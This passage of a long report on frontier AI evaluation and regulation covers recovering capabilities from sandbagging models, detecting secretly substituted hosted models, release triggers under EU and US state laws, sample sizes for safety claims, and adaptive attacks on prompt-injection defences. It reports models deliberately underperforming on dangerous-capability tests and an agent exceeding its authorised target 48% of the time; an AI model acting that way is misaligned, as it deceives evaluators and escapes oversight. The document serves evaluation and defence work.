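| Niyigaba and colleagues' method | 71.4 | 70.3 | 76.8 | 52.3 / 51.6 | 57.1 / 39.2 |

The paper's own method adjusts a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. It selects the heads whose links to related heads weaken most when the model underperforms, and it doesn't need the cue. This method gave the most consistent results, but on the two models trained with a cue, using five worked examples did about as well or better.

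Fine-tuning may have done badly on those two because of the training examples. Niyigaba and colleagues took theirs from a general-knowledge test, while Taylor and colleagues trained on the task they were testing and found that training on other tasks was less reliable. If this explanation is right, evaluators need correct answers to the dangerous questions themselves, which they may be reluctant to write down or share.

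Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, changed the models' activations and left the weights alone. They found the direction v (a vector of length 1) that separates a model's honest runs from its underperforming ones, and replaced each activation h with

h − (h·v)v + t·v

where t is the usual value along v in honest runs. On eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this recovered 94% to 101% of the difference in accuracy between runs with and without the cue, about as much as fine-tuning did. In the model they examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 60% of the way to t. This may explain why earlier attempts to nudge activations in the right direction had failed. The method did not work on circuit-broken models.

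Le and colleagues needed honest runs for comparison, and for the eleven models they produced these runs by supplying the cue. An outside evaluator wouldn't have the cue and would need another way to make the model answer honestly, such as a different prompt or a few honest examples.

No single method worked best on every model, so an evaluator should try several and use the highest score. If none raises the score, the model may lack the skill or may still be hiding it. An evaluator who can only send prompts through an API can't use methods that fine-tune the model or edit its activations, but anyone who later downloads the weights can.

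### The version tested and the version offered

Even a careful test can be run on a different version of a model from the one people end up using. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues note that the later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A decision based only on tests of the earlier version would have relied on an outdated result.

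Developers can also submit a different version of a model for testing than the one they release. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and released a different version to the public. Developers want high scores on a leaderboard, but they have a reason to want low scores on a test for dangerous abilities, so they might send those evaluators an early or weakened version.

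Hosted services can change after the test without announcement. A company that hosts somebody else's model may substitute a smaller or quantized (lower-precision) one to save money, or switch models temporarily when demand is high. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that quantization and fine-tuning can inadvertently affect safety. A weaker substitute usually has weaker dangerous abilities, but it may refuse less reliably. If the switch happens during the test, the evaluator underestimates the real model's dangerous abilities.

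Cai and colleagues found that simple checks often miss such changes. Classifiers trained to tell a quantized model's text from the original's were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers had told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. Asking a model what it is rarely revealed its size or precision. A statistical comparison of outputs caught quantized versions of the smaller models less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the quantized version. Checks based on the probabilities of individual tokens worked better, but many services don't provide those probabilities. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

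A newer method needs only the text of the answers. TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

z = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance)

The sums run over the tokens in the answer. A token's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the advertised model gives it. Honest providers use different settings, including temperature, which controls how random the output is. These tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method first finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still have a z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

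Across 26 apparently honest services, the method's highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. In simulations where providers secretly replaced 10% of answers, the method used 200 requests and detected the replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model from its developer's own platform, where it detected no cases at 10% replacement and only 7% of cases at 25%.

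Suppose an auditor checks 100 services, 10 of which are replacing answers. At a 69% detection rate and a 6.9% false-alarm rate, the auditor would flag about seven dishonest services and six honest ones, so nearly half of the alarms would be false. This example is somewhat pessimistic, because most services in the study had lower false-alarm rates.

The method also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check a closed model such as Astra. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using the summaries of a model's reasoning that a service shows its users. Cai and colleagues think hardware proof of which model ran is a more promising long-term solution.

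### Testing the model with and without its safeguards

An evaluator also has to decide whether to leave the refusals and monitors on. If they stay on during a test of ability, a refusal looks the same as a wrong answer and the model seems less capable than it is. Turning them off avoids this, but then the test can't show how well they would protect the public. AISI lists testing dangerous abilities and testing safeguards as separate areas of its work. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to both the final version and one it calls "railfree", presumably without the usual safeguards.

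| Test | Result | Release decision it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model, with fine-tuning and strong tools | Low ability | Release by any route, including downloadable weights, as far as this risk is concerned |
| Bare model, with prompts and tools only | Low ability | Release through an API without fine-tuning, with a margin for better tools later |
| Bare model | High ability | None without effective safeguards |
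| Model with safeguards on | Few harmful answers despite determined attempts | Release only on routes where the same safeguards operate |
| Model with safeguards on | Low score on a test of ability | None, because the model may have refused questions it could answer |

Published comparisons don't always make the setup clear. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI responded by testing whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", while Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether Astra's safeguards were off too. If they were on, the difference can't be credited to Astra's training alone.

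Good results for a model tested on its own also don't guarantee that every product built on it will behave well. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues this and proposes tests that keep the model fixed while changing the system around it. In its study, three models each answered 15 prompts under four sets of standing instructions, one of which had the model ask about missing details before answering. A company that builds a product on a tested model has to test the product as well, particularly if it adds tools or removes a monitor.

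## Which events trigger a release check

How much a release check covers also depends on the event that triggers it. If a law requires a safety report only when a developer makes a model available to others, the developer can use the model in-house for a year without writing one. Lawmakers can choose from at least six triggers: the start of training, internal use, access for selected partners, a public API, publication of the weights, and a substantial modification. An earlier trigger covers more of the risk, but leaves developers with less of a model to test.

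### Start dates

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

New York's equivalent is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test for "large" developers. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

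Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), duties concerning whistleblowers and disclosure to the state begin on 1 January 2027, while large developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a safety framework and start yearly audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no later date for the report due at deployment, so that duty also appears to start in 2027. All three states set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations.

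### The start of training

When a large training run starts, there is no capable model to misuse. The risk grows during the run, because somebody could steal a partly trained copy and the developer may begin using early versions.

The EU's duties start earliest. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission asks developers to estimate the total compute before the main run. A provider that expects to pass 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. If a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP takes 100 days at a steady speed, the model passes the threshold on day 25. The developer can't wait until then to notify the Commission, because it knew from its plan that the model would pass. The Commission also dates a model's "lifecycle" from the start of the main run, and providers have to assess and reduce systemic risks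 throughout it.

However, these duties fall only on providers, meaning those who place a model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that trains a model purely for its own research could therefore argue that it has no duties.

Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations. A large developer needs a current disclosure statement before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, and Illinois has the same rule. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but does not describe the model.

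Both states define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, a run that has reached 4 × 10^25 operations has not yet produced a frontier model, even though New York already treats the company as a frontier developer. The incident-reporting rules in both states count stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Large developers must, however, describe in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights.

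### Internal use

Once training ends, employees can misuse the model, it can speed up work on its successor, and the developer may lose control of it. Outsiders have no chance to find its weaknesses.

In the EU, using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if the model runs processes essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that screens European job applicants would presumably count, but one that only helps researchers design the next model probably would not.

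California, New York and Illinois require large developers to produce a framework and regular summaries. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that California's framework has to cover the decision to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". New York and Illinois use the same phrase without defining "extensively". In California, a large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or at another reasonable interval that the developer specifies (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). New York and Illinois have similar rules, but in New York a developer needs the state office's agreement to use a different schedule.

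A model deployed the day after a summary is filed can run for three months before officials receive anything about it. The public may learn nothing, because New York and Illinois exempt these summaries from their freedom of information laws. Serious incidents must be reported sooner, within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

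Lawmakers have considered stricter rules. According to a California Legislature summary, the vetoed SB 1047 would have barred developers from using a model that posed an unreasonable risk, except for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model.

### Access for selected partners

When a developer gives a model to partners, the model reaches people the developer doesn't employ and computers the developer may not control. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, is available only to approved partners.

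Under New York's law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The law makes an exception when the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and Illinois's law has the same exception but also covers research on the model. The number of people with access makes no difference, so giving one customer the model for ordinary work would trigger a report even though letting fifty companies test it would not.

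"Primary purpose" is hard to apply to a partner that uses the model daily to write its own software and sends the developer feedback once a week. California's report is also due when a developer deploys a model (DLA Piper, 2025). New York amended its law to match California's more closely, so the same distinction presumably applies there.

The EU's trigger is the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The Commission's examples include copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure and set no minimum number of customers, so a single European customer could be enough.

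If a developer supplies a model to a company outside Europe, and that company builds it into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission still treats the original developer as the provider under the Act. The developer can prevent this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market, but then the company selling the product becomes the provider.

### Public APIs and published weights

Offering a model through a public API triggers all four laws. For a smaller frontier developer, the transparency report required by New York and Illinois covers little more than contact details, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators, but neither state requires a passing score.

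Publishing the weights creates a different risk, because the developer can't withdraw them or monitor their use. Yet the state laws may not require a new report. Suppose a developer offers a model through an API in March and publishes the weights in September. The laws require a report for a "new" model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and in September the model is neither. Read literally, they would let the developer remove every monitor, give the model new tools, or start offering fine-tuning without reporting again.

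In the EU, a model also reaches the market only once, but the duty to assess systemic risk continues after that. The Commission suggests more thorough checks before key decisions in the model's lifecycle, and publishing the weights would surely count as such a decision.

For models without systemic risk, publishing the weights can even reduce a provider's EU duties. If the licence is free and open-source and the provider doesn't charge for the model, it need not prepare the usual technical documentation, and a provider outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. A licence that bans commercial use doesn't qualify for these exemptions. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data.

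### Modifying a model

Fine-tuning can add dangerous skills or weaken refusals after a model has passed its checks. If the original provider, or someone acting on its behalf, fine-tunes the model, the Commission treats the result as the same model. The provider keeps its existing duties and must update its documents.

The state laws require a new transparency report if the developer has "substantially modified" the model. New York and Illinois leave it to large developers to set out in their frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough, and a developer faces a penalty if it doesn't follow what it wrote. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they don't have to set a criterion.

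When another company modifies a model, the EU uses a rule based on compute. The company becomes the provider of the modified model if

compute used for the modification / compute used to train the original > 1/3

If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the limit with a third of the relevant threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise. The table applies the rule to hypothetical cases.

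| Original model (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | Limit (FLOP) | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 | 10^25 | No |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^25 | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| Unknown, with systemic risk | 9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| 9 × 10^24, no systemic risk | 2.9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | No |

In the last row, the combined compute is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP. A single developer that did all this training would be above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but neither company is above it. This can happen whenever the original model used more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because adding a third more compute takes the total past the threshold.

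Repeated modifications could widen the gap. If three unrelated companies modify a model in turn, and each adds 30% to the compute of the version it received, total compute grows by a factor of 1.3^3, or about 2.2, without any of them becoming a provider. If additions were measured against the first model instead, the second company's would be 39% and exceed the limit.

Compute is only a proxy here too. The European Commission's underlying standard is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it calls the one-third rule "indicative". But the reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably took less than 10% of the original compute, and training a model to answer harmful requests can take far less. The rule is therefore least likely to cover the modifications that change the risk with the least compute. The Commission says in its *General FAQ*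 that the limit is high and most fine-tuning will not reach it. In its guidelines, it acknowledges that few modifications currently do, and presents the rule as mainly for the future.

New York has no equivalent of the European limit. A company that adds 9 × 10^25 operations to somebody else's model of 1.5 × 10^26 would be using 60% of the original model's computing power, well above that limit. It still seems to fall outside New York's definition of a frontier developer, which depends on the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use.

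### Audits and the White House accord

A large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, whether or not it releases a model. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted copies of the developer's published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

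The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including its duty to follow its own framework. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

In July, DLA Piper (2026) described this as the only third-party audit requirement in an American AI law. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee auditors, and Virginia has told officials to study a similar system.

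On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

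### One model under four laws

A hypothetical developer has annual revenue above $500 million, operates in all three states and plans to sell in Europe. After 1 January 2028, it trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and uses it internally for six months to write research code. It then gives the model to ten partners, one of them in Germany, for use in their businesses. Finally, it fine-tunes the model with another 3 × 10^24 operations and offers the result through a public API.

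| Event | EU | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts | Duty: notify the Commission and begin assessing risks | Duty: have a framework. No report on this model | Duty: have a framework and a disclosure statement. No report on this model |
| Internal use | No new duty. Risk assessment continues | Duty: send officials summaries of any internal-use assessments | Duty: the same |
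| Partners use the model | Duty: provide documentation, a copyright policy and a training-data summary | Duty: publish a transparency report | Duty: the same |
| Fine-tuned version goes on the API | No new model. Duty to update documents and keep assessing risks | New report only if "substantially modified" | The same |

Under the state laws, the public learns nothing specific about this model during the six months of internal use. If the partners only evaluated it, the first public report would be due at the API launch. Because the fine-tuning used 2% of the original compute, a developer whose framework measured modifications by compute alone might decide that no new report was necessary, even if the fine-tuning had added a dangerous skill.

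In Europe, the German partner would not become a provider if it did the same fine-tuning on its own account, because the fine-tuning would be far below the one-third limit. The developer could dispute even its early duties if it had never intended to release the model. The White House accord creates no legal duty at any stage.

### Choosing a lighter route and misreporting

A developer may lawfully keep a model in-house, exclude the EU market, or let a separate company modify the model with 30% of the original compute. It misreports if it gives officials false information, for instance by describing ordinary customers as evaluators or understating its compute. One test is whether a regulator who knew all the facts would classify the case as the developer did. If so, only a change in the law would close the gap; otherwise, the regulator needs inspections and penalties.

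New York and Illinois prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. New York can also fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a disclosure statement or correct false information in one. That comes to $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to need the statement. The engrossed version of Illinois's bill has the same daily fine.

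The laws also contain some anti-avoidance clauses. All three states add affiliates' revenue to the developer's. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group "acting in concert", which could help a regulator treat two sister companies that split a training run as one developer. In the EU, fine-tuning on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own work, so hiring a contractor doesn't trigger the one-third rule. A provider that sells a product containing its own model has also placed that model on the market.

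Each clause covers one kind of arrangement. Neither New York nor Illinois has a general rule, like those in some countries' tax laws, that lets officials disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid a duty.

### Narrow triggers or triggers based on substance

Supporters of narrow triggers want certainty and low costs. A developer has to know in advance whether a duty applies, especially if a mistake could cost it millions. It can easily tell whether a customer has received a model, but deciding whether the risk has changed significantly requires tests and judgement. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson calls the compute criterion for general-purpose models fairly straightforward and argues that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". Developers update models often, and a full assessment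 before every update would delay them all, including safety fixes.

California's legislature also chose certainty over flexibility. Amendments to SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covers, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Instead, a state department makes yearly recommendations. Developers get plenty of warning of changes, but the definitions can't change until the legislature acts.

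The argument for triggers based on substance is that risk can change long before or after a sale. Thieves can take weights during training, and cheap fine-tuning can undo months of safety work. Developers also choose which events occur, so a narrow trigger is weakest against a company with a strong reason to avoid scrutiny. But a vague standard may lead careful companies to report too much while others wait for a court to interpret it.

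The EU uses numerical thresholds for ordinary cases, but the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold and can look beyond the one-third rule if a modification significantly changes the model. Companies therefore have less certainty than they would under numerical thresholds alone, but more than they would under an undefined standard.

Lawmakers could also add events to the list. Publishing the weights, opening a fine-tuning service and connecting a model to powerful tools are each about as easy to verify as a first sale, and each can raise the risk without changing the model. Naming them in the law would close some of the largest gaps with little loss of certainty about when a check is required. It would not cover the period before release. California's November proposal of independent testing throughout training, development and deployment would do more for that period.

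## Testing a safety claim across many formats

Independent tests like those California has proposed would need an agreed definition of "the model passed". A tester sees only how a model responds to particular requests in particular formats, so a claim that others can check has to name both. For example, a developer might claim that in ten listed formats its model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests of a certain kind. To check this, the tester has to try the same requests in all ten formats, run enough tests in each, and report the worst result as well as the average.

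### Listing the formats

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, recommends that studies publish at least the exact template, the settings that control how the model picks each token, the order of the test items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining results. Its evidence comes from tests of ability, where small formatting changes moved Llama-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. GPT-3.5's accuracy moved by up to 56 points, but the median across 53 tasks was 6.4. The survey treats these figures as a reason to check whether safety scores are equally sensitive, not as proof that they are.

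Some safety scores clearly depend on how the prompt is framed. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 36 prompts about biological research to five models under four framings. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models. For the others, they varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly because of a framing that stressed safety restrictions. An average over the four framings would describe the Anthropic models fairly well but the others poorly.

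The list also has to cover the kind of answer the test asks for. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that asking about hazardous knowledge in multiple-choice form suppressed refusals in two open models with 8 billion weights each. A correct choice didn't predict whether the model would refuse the same question in open-ended form, so the paper recommends reporting both kinds of test. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of the older GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, found that how stable refusals were under small rewordings depended partly on what the prompt asked the model to produce.

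Limits on answer length also affect safety results. In *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a small Gemma 4 model's answers included safety concerns only when the token limit was high enough. A tester who allows long answers may therefore see safer responses than users of a product that cuts answers short.

Graders can also be sensitive to wording. In one part of *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests language models as graders, a Claude Sonnet model returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed answers in 1,000 calls. The calls came in pairs with different wording, and many pairs lacked a verdict. The consistency score was 0.486 if all of those pairs counted as disagreements and 0.746 if they counted as agreements. A safety tester can set upper and lower limits on a model's failure rate in the same way. If a grader finds no harmful answers in 290 tests and returns no verdict on another ten, the failure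 rate in the sample is between 0% and 3.3%.

### Checking that every format contains the same request

A translation can lose a detail, and a blurred image can make a number unreadable. If the model gives a useless answer for that reason, the test has measured the quality of the conversion rather than the model's safety.

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, built checks for a similar problem in tests of AI agents that use a web browser. In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment whose location changes after the agent has seen it. The database holds the correct location, and the pages are only views of the database. The researchers distinguish between the application serving a page, the test software delivering it to the model, and the model understanding it. Logs can establish that a page was served and delivered, but not that the model understood it.

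Before any model runs, the software checks that the change happens once and at the right time, and that the displayed information matches the database. It also checks that a scripted program can complete the task and that deliberately flawed ones fail. If the software can't carry out a check, the task doesn't pass. After each run, the software checks whether the model received the intended information before scoring the result.

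Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 15 of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed the new location, in 2 of 16 when the page had a reminder and a link to the source, and in 0 of 16 when it showed nothing extra. The agent could have found the new location on the source page in all three cases. A tester who wants two formats to contain the same facts therefore has to compare what the model received, not what it could have looked up.

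The way information is delivered can also affect results that appear to measure a model's ability. In an earlier experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 seemed to ignore the updated location in three runs. The logs showed that it had received the location as page text but hadn't opened the screenshot, which it had opened in all six successful runs. Kadu and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the model had failed or the delivery had affected the result.

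The planned screenshot-only version was never tested on a model. In 18 of 144 checks, the page didn't fit on the screen, and 4 of 404 values were unreadable. Stopping there avoided an unfair comparison, but it also means nobody knows whether the results would hold in that interface.

The study measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they refused harmful ones, but a safety tester could adapt the procedure:

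1. Write down what each request asks for, including any names, quantities and conditions.
2. Convert the request into every format on the list.
3. Have someone who hasn't seen the original recover those details from each converted version.
4. If the details don't match in one format, repair the conversion or drop the request from all formats.
5. Add harmless questions in each format to check that the model can read it.

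Using the same requests in every format also makes differences between formats easier to detect. If the format has no effect, a request that gets different results in two formats is equally likely to differ in either direction. In the clinic task, 13 bookings succeeded only when the page showed the new location, and none succeeded only with the reminder. The probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is 2 × 0.5^13, or about 0.0002. A safety tester can use the same calculation for requests that a model refuses in one format and answers in another.

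### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests. If the tests are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. With one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes about 6.3, so the same claim takes about 470 or 630 tests.

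Suppose a model gives no harmful help on 250 test prompts in its chat format, but gives harmful help on 7 of them when the tester removes the chat template. For similar prompts, the first result supports an upper limit of 1.2% on the failure rate, and the second supports a limit of about 5%. A safety claim that covers both formats has to use the higher limit.

The calculation requires independent tests, and rewordings of one request are not independent. Suppose a tester writes ten versions of each of 30 requests, and the results for versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 tests then contain about as much information as 55 independent tests (300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 5.5%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent tests would give.

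More formats bring more chances of a false claim. If a tester makes ten separate claims at 95% confidence, the probability that at least one is wrong can reach 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error among the ten claims, which leaves 0.5% for each:

n = ln(0.005) / ln(0.99) ≈ 528

That makes about 530 tests per format, or 5,300 in all. The correction works even though the formats share the same requests, because it doesn't assume that results in different formats are independent.

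A tester needs fewer tests per format if they commit in advance to a single claim that even the worst format fails less than 1% of the time. A format with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure, so the chance of making the claim when it is false is also at most 5%. But the tester must drop the whole claim if any format fails a test. A tester who wants to remove the failed formats and publish limits for the others needs the number of tests given by the Bonferroni correction.

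| Claim at 95% confidence, with no failures | Tests per format | Tests in all |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% in one format | 59 | 59 |
| Below 1% in one format | 299 | 299 |
| Below 1% in the worst of ten formats, as a single claim | 299 | 2,990 |
| Below 1% in each of ten formats, as separate claims | 528 | 5,280 |
| Below 0.1% in each of ten formats, as separate claims | 5,296 | 52,960 |

Requiring zero failures can reject models that easily meet the safety claim. A model that fails 0.1% of the time in every format fails a tenth as often as the 1% claim allows, yet it has only about a 0.5% chance of passing all 5,280 tests. If the tester instead runs about 1,100 tests per format and allows up to three failures in each, the same model passes about 77% of the time. The tester has to choose the number of failures to allow before seeing the results.

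Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. In a second task, Kadu and colleagues had agents approve insurance claims after a policy limit had changed. Showing the policy again raised Sonnet 5's successes from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10. The p-value was 0.008 before correction, meaning that chance would rarely produce so large a difference. After correction for the paper's twelve tests, it was 0.078, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The effect may well be real, but establishing it would take more than ten pairs of runs.

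### Formats the developer hasn't seen

A developer who knows the ten formats can train the model on them. That improves safety in those formats, but good scores on them no longer indicate how safe the model is in others. An evaluator can withhold some formats from the developer to test whether training for template invariance generalizes.

Extra requests don't make up for a small number of held-out formats. Suppose an evaluator draws ten formats at random from a large pool and the model passes in all of them. The upper limit on the share of failing formats in the pool is

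1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

so a quarter of the pool could still be unsafe, even if the evaluator ran thousands of requests in each of the ten. To claim that fewer than 5% of the formats fail, the evaluator needs 59 of them. The claim also covers only that pool. A random selection of European languages and document types tells the evaluator nothing definite about speech.

A held-out format can also be used for only one valid test. Once the developer learns that the model failed in it and fixes the problem, the format is no longer held out, and the next test needs a new one. The evaluator can publish a hash of the held-out list before testing so that anyone can later confirm that nobody changed the list, but the hash doesn't keep the list secret.

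Kadu and colleagues tested their own checking software on ten held-out cases fixed in advance, each a valid or deliberately altered record of a run. They don't treat the result as blind evidence because the file of cases had been read before the test and one of their scripts already contained a note about a particular case.

The researchers also had other AI models design altered records. When GPT-6 wrote the specifications from the rules alone and the researchers built the records, the software accepted none of the 26 altered records as clean. When a Gemini agent both designed and built the records, the software accepted 12 of 39. The researchers dispute many of Gemini's expected verdicts, and the software accepted only 2 of the 29 undisputed cases. Outside designers can therefore find gaps a developer missed, but someone has to check their cases too.

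In a case they wrote themselves, the researchers altered a record so that the pages still showed an old value after the database had changed, and all five of their checking programs accepted it. The check that would have caught the mismatch ran only before the experiments. A safety tester should compare the formats again in the logs of the actual test, since a conversion that worked in preparation can fail later.

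### Testing against someone who searches for failures

All of these calculations concern requests drawn at random from some collection, which is not how an opponent chooses them. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 versions of a request gets a harmful answer. A tester who tries 300 random versions has a 99.7% chance of seeing no harmful answers. A program that tries a million versions will almost certainly find one, and an opponent who learns from near misses may need far fewer attempts.

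In adaptive testing, testers know how a defence works and tailor their attacks to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of 12 recent defences, although the original papers for most of the 12 reported rates near zero. Results from a fixed set of known attacks therefore can't support a claim about determined opponents.

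An adaptive test also has to measure how much a defence hinders users, because otherwise a system that blocks everything would get a perfect score. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences that check an agent's actions instead of its text. Besides the attackers' success rate, testers record how much useful work the agent completes compared with an undefended one, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much the monitor slows it down. The paper leaves open whether such defences would withstand strong adaptive attacks.

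The main figure reported should be the best result that any group of testers achieves. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) does this for four kinds of attacker with different amounts of information about the defence. None of their 12 attempts to make the system authorise a forbidden action succeeded. If the attempts were a random sample, this result would be consistent with a success rate of up to 22%, but attackers who adapt are not a random sample. The paper's exhaustive check of the possible cases is stronger evidence for its guarantee, so the attacks mainly test whether the working system matches the design.

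When testers search for a long time and find little, the hours they spent are more informative than a percentage. In the paid testing described earlier, testers spent about 1,700 hours on Anthropic's latest classifier system and found no attack that worked on all eight questions. If testers find such attacks at a steady rate, the upper limit on that rate at 95% confidence is 3 / 1,700 per hour, or about one attack per 570 hours. This limit applies to people with the same skills, tools and information, and a newly published method could quickly lower the 570-hour figure.

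### A guarantee against small edits

For some changes of format, a mathematical proof can replace the search. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check, a method that protects against tokens an attacker adds to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. The method removes up to d tokens from the prompt in every way the guarantee has to cover, then runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of these, the method treats the prompt as harmful.

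If the filter correctly flags a harmful request P and someone adds up to d tokens to it, one of the shortened versions will have exactly those tokens removed. That version is P, which the filter flags, so the method catches the altered prompt whichever tokens the person added.

The proof extends the filter's measured accuracy to all the edits it covers. If a tester gives the filter 300 independent harmful requests in their plain form and it catches every one, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of such requests. Erase-and-check makes the same figure hold for every permitted addition, so the tester doesn't have to search for the worst one. If the filter misses a plain request, the proof guarantees nothing about any version of it.

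The number of versions to check depends on where the extra tokens may appear. For a prompt of 50 tokens and additions of up to 20, the numbers are as follows.

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 114 trillion |

The paper names running time as the method's main limitation. The method also raises the risk of false alarms on harmless prompts, because the filter can wrongly flag any of the extra versions it checks. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks raise the false-alarm rate to about 2%, and 811 checks raise it to about 56%. Errors on overlapping texts tend to occur together, so the real increase would be smaller, but the paper reports that accuracy on safe prompts does fall as more tokens are erased.

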